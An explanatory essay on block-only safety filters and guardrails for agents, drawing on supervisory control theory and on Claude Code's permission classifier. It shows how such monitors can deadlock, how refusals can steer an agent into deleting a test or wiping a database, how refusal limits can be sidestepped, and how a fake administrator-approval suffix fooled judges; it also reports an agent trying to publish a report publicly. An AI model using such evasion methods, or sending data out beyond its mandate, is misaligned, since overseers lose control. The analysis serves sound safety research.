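# Steering an agent by selectively blocking its actions, and whether block-only safety filters are harmless

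## What is a block-only safety filter, and why is it thought to be harmless?

A block-only safety filter checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect, and either allows or blocks it. The filter cannot choose a different action or start one of its own. Engineers put such filters around factory machines, industrial controllers, robots and, more recently, language models that operate software. Control theorists call them supervisors, computer scientists call them execution monitors, and machine-learning researchers call them shields or guardrails.

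Many designers consider a block-only filter the cautious choice, because a component that can only block actions seems unable to make anything worse. There is a good argument for this view, but it depends on premises that people rarely write down.

An agent, in this context, is any system that repeatedly observes its situation, proposes an action and acts: a program, a robot, or a language model with tools such as a command line or an email account. Its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it goes through. With a filter in place, the agent observes the current state and proposes an action, and the filter receives the proposal, usually with some record of what has happened so far. If the filter allows the action, it takes effect and the state changes. If the filter refuses, something else happens in place of the action, even if that is only the passing of time. This is the default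 action: standing still, waiting, or keeping the last setting. Then the agent observes again and makes a new proposal. (When a language model turns down a request by its own decision, with no separate filter involved, it declines, which is a different matter.)

An interlocked guard on an industrial press is a familiar example of a block-only filter. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, describes such guards as keeping a machine from starting until the guard is back in place. When a worker presses the start button with the guard open, the worker proposes an action, the interlock blocks it, and the machine stands still, which is the default action. OSHA adds that putting the guard back should not by itself restart the machine. Somebody has to press the button again, so the interlock never starts the machine.

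Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter of the same kind. The agent works through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, fetch a web page or use some other program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that allows or refuses tool calls before they run. Calls that only read files skip the check, and so do edits inside the user's own project. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and turns to the user, or the process ends if there is no user to ask. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use auto mode by default from August 14, 2026, with most other Claude apps to follow at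 the end of October.

### Refusing, substituting and forcing

Many safety components do more than block actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to shield a learning agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to blocking all the others in advance. A shield placed after the agent monitors the action the agent chooses and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe action that the shield chooses.

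A component can also force an action that nobody proposed. The press guard does this as well as refusing actions. When a worker opens it while the machine is running, the interlock cuts the power and stops the moving parts.

A filter that substitutes or forces actions can do harm, because it can choose bad ones. Refusing an action is more like substituting one than it seems. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a formal model of filters for tool-using agents, in which a filter can allow an action, block it, or substitute another. Blocking in this model means replacing the proposed action with a designated "no-op", an action with no external effect, so a refusal is a substitution where the substitute is always the same. For a coding agent, the substitute does almost nothing. For a drone in flight, it might be hovering or keeping the last throttle setting, both of which have physical effects.

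### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a technical sense in this literature, narrower than the everyday one, and the argument for harmlessness leans on it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ, its first i states, that no continuation β can bring back into P:

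σ ∉ P ⟹ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

One of their examples is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in their critical sections, the code that uses a shared resource, at the same time. If two processes break this rule, the violation happens at a definite point and nothing later undoes it. Ray calls the finite sequence of steps ending at that point a bad prefix.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning α, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies it:

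∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

An example is guaranteed service, which means that the system eventually answers every request. The answer may still come however long a request has waited, so no finite stretch of behaviour can violate the property.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. People usually want both from a program. For example, a payroll program should never pay the wrong amount, but it should also eventually pay. A program that does nothing satisfies the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement. In *Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which an algorithm satisfies trivially if no process ever enters its critical section.

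### The argument for harmlessness

One version of the argument is that a block-only filter lets through only actions the agent proposed anyway. The filter cannot write an email, move a robot arm or delete a file; it can only stop the agent from doing so. Provided that the default action is something the agent could have done itself, such as waiting, the filter can remove trajectories from the set of those the agent might follow but cannot add any. The worst trajectory in this smaller set cannot be worse than the worst in the original set. So even if the filter's rules are foolish, the worst that can happen with it is no worse than the worst that could have happened without it.

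This result is attractive to people who build safeguards. They do not need to understand or trust the agent. They can also use filters by different authors in sequence, since an action then takes effect only if every filter allows it, and the combination is still block-only. Letting a harmful action through also becomes a much more serious error than blocking an acceptable one, which only wastes a little time.

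Anthropic's engineers reason in roughly this way about their permission check. On 10,000 real tool calls its false-block rate was 0.4 percent; on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 17 percent. They write that a false positive "costs a single retry", because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. If that is the whole price, it makes sense to refuse when in doubt, and the fast first stage of the classifier carries an instruction to do just that. (A slower second stage then looks again at whatever the first one flagged.)

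Ray gives a precise version of the argument, based on what a refusal does. Ray judges a run by its effect trace, which is the sequence of actions that went through, with all no-ops deleted. The run is safe if no finite beginning of that trace is a bad prefix. Suppose an assistant can make payments, but may not send any one recipient more than $100 a day. It has already sent a recipient $80 that day and now proposes to send $30 more. The filter refuses, which adds a no-op to the record. Because no-ops are deleted, the effect trace is still a single transfer of $80, and it would remain so after a thousand more refusals.

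A refusal can therefore never complete a violation of a safety property in this model. This result does not depend on probabilities, and it holds for every stream of proposals, including those from an agent that an attacker has taken over. Refusing is thus a safe fallback at every step, and Ray uses this to prove a theorem about which policies such filters can enforce.

Ray states that the model omits the delay a refusal causes, whether the agent can see the refusal, what the agent then writes to memory, any retries, and side effects on counters. Where these change later proposals, Ray uses a separate model in which the next state depends on the filter's decision.

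### What the argument takes for granted

Both versions of the argument are logically valid. If a block-only filter does harm, some premise must be false, and five premises matter.

The default action has to be safe. In computer security, this premise underlies the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which E. Glaser suggested in 1965 and Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, users have no access by default, and the system grants it only under stated conditions. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, quotes their view that refusing permission is "a safe situation", since people will quickly detect the mistake, and sets out the reasoning as a syllogism: denied access is a safe state, a user whose request fails is back in that state, and so the system has failed safely. Massacci finds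 that this reasoning tacitly assumes the system's purpose is to use information. If Alice asks for more access and does not get it, she can still use what she could before, so she is no worse off.

That reasoning fails once software controls physical things. Alshiekh and colleagues give a simple safety property, that the level of a water tank should never fall below one litre. If the tank is draining and a filter keeps blocking the action that opens the inlet valve, the level will fall below the limit. Ray's result avoids this problem only because the effect trace contains just the agent's actions, not the water level. Alpern and Schneider even list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and a filter can cause a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen, just by blocking actions.

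Blocking an action can cause dispute even when it only leaves a car parked. *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, covers devices that keep a car from starting when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. Manufacturers disagreed over whether the devices should have an emergency override. One objected that an override would let a drunk driver start the car, and NHTSA left the choice to the states.

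The claim that block-only filters are harmless also requires harm to mean only the violation of a safety property. By that standard, a filter that refuses everything is harmless. When Ray calibrated 23 language-model judges to miss at most 5 percent of violations, the procedure set every one of them to refuse everything. Saltzer and Schroeder trust refusals, yet they list unauthorized denial of use, along with leaks and tampering, as a kind of security violation. Refusals can also violate a safety property when there is a deadline. "The assistant eventually pays the invoice" is a liveness property, which no finite number of refusals can violate. Adding a deadline, as in "The assistant pays the invoice by Friday," makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone, and refusals alone can cause the assistant to miss it.

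The argument also assumes that refusals don't change what the agent proposes later. The claim that the agent proposed an action "anyway" hides this assumption. The agent did propose every action that got through, but it might never have proposed some of them if the filter had allowed an earlier one. Current guardrails are designed to change later proposals. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, describes a guardrail that returns a short explanation with each refusal to steer the agent's next proposal, which the agent makes from the same state. If no proposal passes within a fixed budget, the run ends as a failure. Anthropic's view that a false block does little harm depends on the same effect, since one retry is enough only if the agent proposes something different the second time.

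After a refusal, the agent's next proposal can be better or worse than the one blocked. In an experiment in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guardrail refused 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to reach the outcome the user had authorized. The guardrail also refused 9 authorized proposals, and each time the agent failed to reach the authorized outcome. Anthropic reports an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the filter caught. Going by Anthropic's account, an ordinary fault caused the upload to fail, but a refusal could easily have led to the same fallback. Ray shows with a minimal example that unfiltered runs cannot reveal such effects. Two systems behave identically without a filter, and their judges have identical error rates, but after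 a refusal at the first step one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

The filter's inputs must also be trustworthy. A filter judges a proposed action from text describing the action and its context, and other people may have written part of that text. Ray added a short suffix claiming an administrator's prior approval, leaving the underlying items and their correct labels unchanged. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Text that makes a benign action look dangerous would instead cause wrongful refusals, letting its author decide when the filter refuses. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls, partly to prevent such manipulation. As a result, it cannot distinguish a job number that came from a real query from one the agent invented.

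The last premise is that the filter doesn't change how likely each outcome is. Comparing worst cases doesn't show how often each case occurs. Suppose an agent picks action A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. If a filter refuses A until the agent picks something else, the agent ends up taking B 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent. Blocking A adds no new possible outcomes, but it makes the remaining ones more likely.

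## When does a supervisor that can only disable actions leave a system stuck?

If a block-only filter blocks every path from some state to the end of the task, an agent that enters that state can never finish. Control theorists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with factories in mind. Given a finite model of the system, they can determine exactly when the problem arises and how to avoid it.

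Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory. Their 1987 paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest "controllable" set of runs within those the designer permits. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall that computer scientists found the idea trivial and control engineers found it impractical. One reviewer said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the paper. Ramadge and Wonham chose the word "supervisor" because a "controller" conventionally forces things to happen, while their component can only disable them.

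### The model

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), model the system under control, which they call the plant, as an automaton. It has states, events that move it from one state to another, an initial state, and some marked states, in which a task counts as finished. One of their examples is a machine that is idle, working or down. The events start, finish, breakdown and repair move it between these states. The idle state is marked because a machine that returns to it has completed a cycle of work. For an AI agent, the events might be its tool calls and anything else that can happen in its environment.

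L is the set of all finite sequences of events that can occur in the plant from its initial state, and Lm is the set of sequences in L that end in a marked state.

A supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. Let Σu be the set of uncontrollable events. Formally, a supervisor is a function f that maps each history w in L to the set f(w) of events the supervisor enables, which must include all of Σu. The plant can then take any enabled event that is possible in its current state, and the supervisor cannot choose which one.

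This is a block-only filter in different notation. A filter allows or blocks each action when the agent proposes it, while f specifies in advance which of all possible actions are allowed. Disabling an event leaves the state unchanged, so if anything can happen while the agent waits, the model has to include it as an uncontrollable event.

Which actions a supervisor must disable can depend on the system's whole history, not just its current state. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gives the example of a printer whose owner wants to fix it after its first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the same broken state both times, but the supervisor has to disable selling the first time and fixing the second time.

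### What disabling alone can enforce

"Blocking" has a technical meaning here, and a supervisor can refuse many actions without being blocking. A system is nonblocking if every run that can occur is the beginning of some run that finishes the task. Write pre(K) for the set of all beginnings of runs in K, counting each run as a beginning of itself. The condition is then

pre(Lm) = L

With a supervisor in place, the same equation must hold for the runs that the supervisor leaves possible. Cai gives an equivalent definition in terms of states, which requires that the system be able to get to a marked state from every state it can reach. A reachable state with no path to a marked state is a blocking state. If no event is possible there, it is a deadlock. Otherwise the system can keep moving but can never reach a marked state. Dony (2025), in *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event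 Systems*, proves that removing transitions leaves a state with no path to the marked state exactly when every original path between them loses at least one transition.

Now let K be the set of runs that a designer is willing to permit. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

pre(K)Σu ∩ L ⊆ pre(K)

Whenever an uncontrollable event can follow the beginning of a permitted run, the extended sequence must also be the beginning of a permitted run. Otherwise, the system can leave the permitted set through an event that no supervisor can disable.

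Their central theorem has a version for safety and a version for finishing tasks. For safety, let K be a nonempty subset of L. Some supervisor restricts the plant to exactly the runs in K if and only if K is controllable and contains all the beginnings of its own runs. For tasks, let K be a nonempty subset of Lm. Some nonblocking supervisor makes K exactly the set of finished runs if and only if K is controllable and

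pre(K) ∩ Lm = K

This equation means that if a run in K passes through a marked state, K must also contain the shorter run that ends there, because a supervisor cannot make a finished task count as unfinished.

The theorem holds because the supervisor can disable only controllable events. If K is controllable, uncontrollable events never lead out of pre(K), so the supervisor can keep the system inside by disabling just the controllable events that would lead out after each history in pre(K). If K is not controllable, some uncontrollable event leads out of pre(K), and the supervisor cannot disable it.

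### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to convert a company's live database to a new format. It can convert the database in place or convert a copy.

| State | Event | Type | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a: start converting the live database | controllable | 1 |
| 0 | b: copy the database and convert the copy | controllable | 2 |
| 1 | c: commit the conversion | controllable | 3 (marked) |
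| 1 | u: the connection drops | uncontrollable | 4 |
| 2 | e: switch over to the copy | controllable | 3 (marked) |
| 4 | d: wipe the database | controllable | 5 (forbidden) |

The obvious safety filter refuses d and allows everything else. The possible runs are then the empty run, a, b, ac, au and be. None of them enters state 5, so the filter is safe. But no finished run begins with au. Once the connection drops, the system deadlocks in state 4 with a half-converted database, because the filter refuses the only action left.

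If the agent could have rebuilt the database from a backup after state 5 and completed the job, the plant was nonblocking before anyone added the filter, and the filter left the agent stuck by refusing d. If the agent could not have recovered from state 5 either, the task was already impossible to complete when the connection dropped, and the filter only made the agent stop instead of causing a disaster.

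To avoid the deadlock, the designer might permit only the runs that finish, K = {ac, be}. This set is not controllable, because a begins a permitted run and u can follow a, but au does not begin a permitted run. Since the supervisor cannot disable u, it has to disable a at the start, which leaves be as the only run that finishes.

The filter that blocks only the dangerous action can get stuck. The nonblocking supervisor avoids this by blocking action a, which breaks no rule and which a guardrail that checked each action separately would allow. Blocking a also rules out the run ac, which is acceptable. The theory has no probabilities, so the supervisor blocks a whether the connection drops half the time or one time in a million. If drops were that rare and a person could repair a half-converted database by hand, it would probably be better to allow a and accept the occasional deadlock.

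### Computing the most permissive supervisor

Disabling every controllable event is often safe but useless, so Ramadge and Wonham look for the supervisor that permits as much as possible. Such a supervisor exists because the union of controllable sets is itself controllable. Every beginning in the union comes from one of the sets, and that set already allows any uncontrollable event that could come next. The union of all the controllable subsets of K is therefore the largest controllable subset.

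For a finite automaton, a program can find it by deleting states. When the requirement is a list of forbidden states, Cai's algorithm amounts to this:

1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every state that the system can no longer reach, and every state from which it can no longer reach a marked state.
3. Delete every state in which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

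The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads from a surviving state to a deleted one. In the database example, state 5 is deleted first. State 4 follows because it has no path to state 3, and then state 1, because u leads from it to state 4. States 0, 2 and 3 survive, and the supervisor disables a. Without the option of copying the database, state 0 would also be deleted, leaving no states and therefore no nonblocking supervisor. Disabling a would still keep the system safe, but the system would stay in state 0 forever.

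The repetition is necessary because each deletion can cause another. Cai describes a warehouse robot that has to deliver items without entering an area where people work. Traffic lights control only some of its movements. No light stops the robot from driving into the people's area from one of the shelf areas, so the algorithm deletes that shelf area. This leaves a stretch of corridor with no route to the drop-off point, so the algorithm deletes that stretch too. No light stops the robot from entering it from the stretch before, so the algorithm also deletes the earlier stretch. The final supervisor therefore keeps the robot off the upper route entirely, blocking it several moves before it could have reached the people's area.

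The algorithm stops because it can delete only finitely many states. It never deletes a state that a nonblocking supervisor could have kept, so the result is the most permissive nonblocking supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham show that if the plant has m states and the automaton for the requirement has n, their version of the computation reaches its final result after at most mn rounds, each taking polynomial time.

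Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and can be used only by the cat or only by the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door but one. The two animals must never share a room, and must always be able to get back to where they started. The most permissive supervisor lets either animal leave first, then shuts the other in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor also limits it to rooms from which it can return.

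The difficulty in practice is the size of the model. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, a factory cell with ten machines of five states each already has 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combined states.

A real supervisor also may not see every event, so it must make the same decision after any two histories it cannot tell apart. According to Wonham and colleagues, there is in general no single most permissive supervisor in this case. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that computing a supervisor is easy when the supervisor observes every event and intractable in general when it does not. This matters for guardrails such as Anthropic's, whose classifier does not see the results of tool calls.

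### When two nonblocking supervisors deadlock together

A chain of safe block-only filters is itself safe. But even if each filter is nonblocking, the chain may not be.

Suppose an agent has to run a test suite (x) and make a backup (y) before a release, in either order. One team's filter blocks the backup until the tests have run, perhaps to avoid backing up broken code. Another team's filter blocks the tests until there is a backup, in case the tests damage something. With only the first filter, the agent can finish in the order xy, and with only the second, in the order yx. With both, neither action can go first, so the agent deadlocks before doing anything.

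Ramadge and Wonham give the general condition. If K₁ and K₂ are the sets of finished runs under each nonblocking supervisor alone, the pair is nonblocking if and only if

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂)

Whenever both supervisors accept a history as a promising start, there must be a way to finish it that both accept. In the example, K₁ = {xy} and K₂ = {yx} have no run in common, so no history can be finished in a way both accept. The condition fails because both supervisors accept the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, as a promising start.

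The equation always holds if each set contains all the beginnings of its own runs, as it does when the requirements concern only safety. A team that tests its combined filters only for safety will therefore never discover this kind of conflict.

Two small supervisors are easy to check by building the combined automaton and looking for states with no path to a marked one, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, reports that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem and that experts believe none exists. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) classifies the problem as PSPACE-complete when the number of components is unspecified, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with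 an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. This is a worst-case result, and some optimisation techniques help.

Supervisors that act on the same system do not always conflict. Ramadge and Wonham describe a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it, with rules about overflow, underflow and the order of repairs. A single supervisor that enforces all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. A set of small supervisors, one of which just counts the parts in the buffer, has the same effect without conflict.

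When supervisors conflict, a designer can add another one to coordinate them. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes computing a supervisor for each requirement separately, checking for conflicts, and computing a coordinator if there are any. The coordinator also works only by disabling events. It could not help in the release example because no run satisfies both teams, so somebody would have to change one of the rules. Wonham and colleagues warn that even when a coordinator exists, computing it can be as infeasible as computing one big supervisor.

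Another approach is to design the filters in order. In *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems with Infinite Behavior*, Zhang and Cai (2017) compute a supervisor for safety, treat the plant and this supervisor together as a new plant, and then compute a supervisor for liveness for that new plant. The two supervisors cannot conflict, because the second is designed to account for everything the first disables. For guardrails, whoever writes a new filter would have to know what the existing ones block.

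### Reachable is weaker than reached

A nonblocking supervisor guarantees that the system can always still finish, but not that it will. Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues (2017) describe the difference in terms of marked states in *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability*. Nonblocking means that the system can reach a marked state from wherever it is, whereas liveness means that it will return to one infinitely often.

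Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones, two of which are service areas for customers. After roadworks close one route, the standard method produces a nonblocking supervisor. The vehicle can always reach a customer, but it can also drive back and forth between two storage zones indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, which requires every path to reach a marked state within N steps, and show how to compute the most permissive supervisor that guarantees it.

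The bound N is there because a supervisor affects infinite runs only through their finite beginnings, as Zhang and Cai note. Suppose that in state 2 of the database example the agent can also check the copy once more (w), which leaves it in state 2. The system is still nonblocking, because e remains possible after any number of checks, but the agent could go on checking forever. To exclude that endless run, a supervisor has to disable w at some definite point, either from the start or after, say, the tenth check. This also excludes all the runs in which the agent would have checked a few more times and then finished.

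Ramadge and Wonham prove that a nonblocking supervisor can restrict the plant to a set of infinite runs only if the set is controllable and contains any infinite run of the plant whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of runs in the set. "The agent eventually stops checking" fails the second condition unless the plant itself rules out endless checking, whereas "the agent checks at most ten times" meets it.

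A supervisor that avoids deadlock can still leave a system stuck. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, consider a robot that has to keep inspecting one zone and return to another to recharge. An established method for infinite runs gives a supervisor under which the robot never stops in the model, but it can move in and out of the inspection zone forever without recharging. Jiao and colleagues require the supervisor to be nonblocking and to avoid both deadlock and livelock. They define livelock as an endless run that visits marked states only finitely often or never.

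Even a strict bound doesn't guarantee that the system will finish when the plant includes an agent that makes choices. In the model, the plant generates events spontaneously, so if the supervisor disables everything except e, e happens next. A real agent might propose nothing, or keep proposing what the supervisor has just refused. In the database example, an agent that insists on a will stay in state 0 indefinitely, even though the supervisor is nonblocking in the model. The route through b is available only if the agent can propose b. A filter can therefore be nonblocking in a model that omits which actions the agent tends to propose, even when the actual closed loop never completes a task.

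### What forcing adds

In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) point out that many real implementations force events as well as disabling them. They also note that a supervisor that is correct in the disable-only theory does not always give a correct implementation, especially with respect to nonblocking. They extend the theory with forcible events, which a supervisor can make happen before any other event.

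An event can be forcible whether or not the supervisor can disable it. A pedestrian can force crossing the street by speeding up in front of a slow car, and can disable it by staying on the kerb when a fast car approaches. Landing a plane is forcible but not controllable, because the supervisor can make the plane land within, for example, 15 minutes, but cannot keep it in the air forever.

With forcing, the controllability condition becomes weaker. At each point of a permitted run, it is enough that one of the following holds:

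- no uncontrollable event leads out of the permitted set
- some forcible event stays inside the set, and the supervisor uses forcing to preempt every event that is not forcible.

Reniers and Cai prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a nonblocking supervisor that can both disable and force actions. They also show that a most permissive supervisor of this kind exists, and give an algorithm to compute it.

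If c is forcible in the database example, the supervisor can allow a and force the commit as soon as the agent reaches state 1, before the connection can drop. Both ac and be are then available again, and the agent cannot reach state 4. If e were forcible, forcing it would also stop the agent from checking its copy forever, without disabling w.

Forcing also helps with deadlines. Several earlier models treat a clock tick as an event, usually an uncontrollable one, and let a forcible event preempt it. A supervisor that can only disable events cannot prevent the tick. Likewise, a supervisor that could force the inlet valve open might save the draining water tank.

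A supervisor that can force events is no longer block-only. In the database example, it commits a conversion that the agent may not have proposed to commit, and if the conversion was faulty, the supervisor has made the fault permanent. The supervisor also has to act fast enough. In the theory, a forced event always preempts the others, but a real connection can drop while the commit is being sent, which leaves the agent back in state 4.

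## How far can refusals alone steer an agent?

Suppose someone controls a block-only filter and wants the agent to take one action. The filter cannot propose that action, but it can block every other action until the agent proposes it. How well this works depends on how often the agent would propose the action anyway and on what it does after a refusal.

### One choice

Let p(x) be the probability that the agent proposes option x in its current state, and a(x) the probability that the filter allows x if proposed. Assume for now that after a refusal the agent draws again from the same distribution p.

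On any one draw, the chance that the agent proposes x and the filter allows it is p(x)a(x). Adding this up over all the options gives Z = Σ p(y)a(y), the chance that a draw ends in some allowed action. The agent therefore takes x on its first draw with probability p(x)a(x), on its second with probability (1−Z)p(x)a(x), and so on. The sum of this series is

q(x) = p(x)a(x) / Z

and the agent makes 1/Z proposals on average.

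The formula can also be used to design a filter that produces a chosen distribution of outcomes. Let q be any target distribution that gives no weight to options the agent never proposes. Let M be the largest value of q(x)/p(x), and let the filter allow x with probability a(x) = q(x)/(M·p(x)), which is never more than 1. Then p(x)a(x) = q(x)/M, and these terms add up to 1/M, so the outcomes follow q exactly. On average, it takes M proposals to get one allowed. Statisticians use the same procedure, called rejection sampling, to turn draws from a convenient distribution into draws from the one they want.

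No filter can do this with fewer proposals on average, even if it varies its decisions from one proposal to the next. The agent cannot take x more often than it proposes x, and the expected number of times it proposes x is p(x) multiplied by the expected total number of proposals. For the agent to take each x with probability q(x), the expected total must therefore be at least q(x)/p(x) for every x.

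Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test. It proposes fixing the code with probability 0.90, asking the user with probability 0.07, skipping the test with probability 0.02 and deleting the test with probability 0.01. A filter that refuses the first three makes deletion certain. Here M = 1/0.01 = 100, so the agent makes 100 proposals on average, and the filter refuses 99 of them. The filter refuses only harmless actions, and the agent itself proposes the deletion.

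Few agents would draw a hundred times from an unchanged distribution. A more realistic agent might never repeat a refused option, and choose among the remaining ones in their original proportions. This agent deletes the test after at most three refusals, and about 2.5 on average. If the filter refuses a fixed list of options, both agents end up with the same distribution of outcomes, and remembering refusals only reduces the number of refusals needed to steer the agent.

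Smaller changes still require refusals, though fewer. Raising the chance of deletion from 1 percent to 2 percent with the agent that redraws requires M to be at least 2, so the filter must refuse about half of what the agent proposes.

### A sequence of choices

Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row, each between two options, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. A filter can steer the agent down any one of them by refusing the wrong option whenever the agent proposes it. If the agent then proposes the other option, the filter needs at most one refusal per step. It needs five refusals on average if the agent is equally likely to propose either option first at each step.

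A filter can steer an agent onto a path that the agent would almost never take on its own. If the agent chooses between two options at each of ten steps, and prefers one by 90 percent to 10 every time, its chance of choosing the less likely option at all ten steps is one in ten billion. The filter can still produce that path with at most ten refusals.

Steering takes so few refusals because the filter acts at every step. Suppose an agent has to choose between two equally likely options at each of ten steps. If it submitted complete plans and drew a new one at random after each refusal, it would submit 1,024 plans on average before reaching the one the filter allows. When the filter checks each step separately, the agent needs an average of only two proposals per step, or 20 in all, even if it sometimes repeats a refused action, because a later refusal doesn't undo the steps already allowed.

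The one-step result applies after every history, so it extends to whole policies. A filter that knows how likely the agent is to propose each action can make the agent follow any other policy that only picks actions the agent has some chance of proposing. Within this limit, the filter controls the agent's actions as fully as someone who had taken over the agent.

To use this control deliberately, the filter's owner has to know where each action leads. But a filter with badly chosen rules will send the agent down the same path if it happens to refuse the same options, even if nobody intends it.

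### A filter that refuses little

Most working filters allow nearly everything, which limits how much they can steer. Suppose that after every history the filter refuses at most a share r of what the agent might propose, counting each option by its probability. Then Z is at least 1−r, and the one-step formula gives

q(x) ≤ p(x) / (1−r)

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to each action the same way whether or not there is a filter, so those factors cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities with and without it. The filter therefore makes a trajectory of T steps at most (1−r)^(−T) times as likely as it would otherwise be. The same limit holds for any set of such trajectories, such as all those in which the agent deletes a database.

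| Steps | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 13 | 194 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 169 | about 38,000 |
| 200 | 7.5 | about 28,500 | about 1.4 billion |

For r = 0.05 and T = 50, the factor is about 13. If the agent had one chance in a million of doing something terrible, the filter could raise this to at most about 13 in a million. That is reassuring, but the factor grows exponentially with the length of the task, and in the lower right of the table it is too large for the bound to rule out much.

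A filter can reach the limit. Suppose an agent makes 50 choices, each time picking a usual option with probability 0.95 and an alternative with probability 0.05. It picks the usual option all 50 times in only 7.7 percent of runs. A filter that always refuses the alternative raises this to 100 percent, a 13-fold increase. The filter refuses only an option that the agent would pick 5 percent of the time at each choice, yet it rules out 92 percent of the original runs.

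The bound requires r to hold in every state, not just on average. Suppose a filter allows everything at 49 of 50 steps, and at the remaining step blocks every action except deleting the coding agent's test. It refuses an average of 2 percent of first proposals over the 50 steps, yet makes the deletion 100 times as likely. Anthropic's classifier refused 0.4 percent of acceptable calls, but that figure is an average over real tool calls, so it can't be used as r in the formula. If r were 0.4 percent in every state, the factor over 50 steps would be only 1.2.

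The derivation also assumes that refusals don't change the agent's proposals. After a refusal, the agent draws again from the same distribution, and its later proposals depend only on the actions that went through. Ray's no-op model makes a similar simplification. This simplification does not fit systems such as ToolSafe and TRIAD, which feed the guardrail's output back into the agent's planning.

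When the assumption fails, the increase in harmful actions can far exceed the bound. Suppose that an agent left alone would wipe a disk in one run out of 10,000. A filter refuses 5 percent of its proposals, and after a refusal the agent gives up on the tidy approach and proposes wiping the disk half the time, which the filter allows. The agent now wipes the disk in at least 2.5 percent of runs, 250 times as often as before. The bound for a single step would have allowed an increase of about 5 percent. I think this is the most important gap between the arithmetic and real language-model agents, and only measurements of the agent and filter running together can fill it.

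### What limits steering

Refusals cannot make an agent take an action it never proposes. Language models assign some tiny probability to almost any output, so a filter could in principle steer them to almost any action by refusing everything else. In practice, the number of proposals needed limits this, because an action with a probability of one in a trillion takes a trillion proposals on average.

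By the controllability theorem, uncontrollable events also limit what a filter can enforce. The filter cannot cause these events either, but it can wait for them. In the database example from the previous section, suppose the filter's owner wants the agent to wipe the database. The filter refuses b, the safe option of converting a copy, so the agent starts converting the live database. The filter then repeatedly refuses c, the commit. If the connection has a one in 1,000 chance of dropping during each attempt, there is a 63 percent chance that it drops within 1,000 attempts. Once it drops, the only action left is d, which wipes the database, and the filter allows it.

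This plan fails if the agent gives up early, as Claude Code does after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Under the three-in-a-row limit, the filter can get the failing test deleted only if deletion is among the agent's first three proposals. The chance of this is 3 percent for the agent that redraws from the same distribution and 36 percent for the agent that never repeats a refused option.

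Limits on consecutive or total refusals do little against a filter that spreads its refusals out. On the ten-step path, an allowed action follows every refusal, so the filter never refuses twice in a row and refuses at most ten times in total. It can select any of the 1,024 paths without reaching either limit.

### Attackers who tamper with a supervisor

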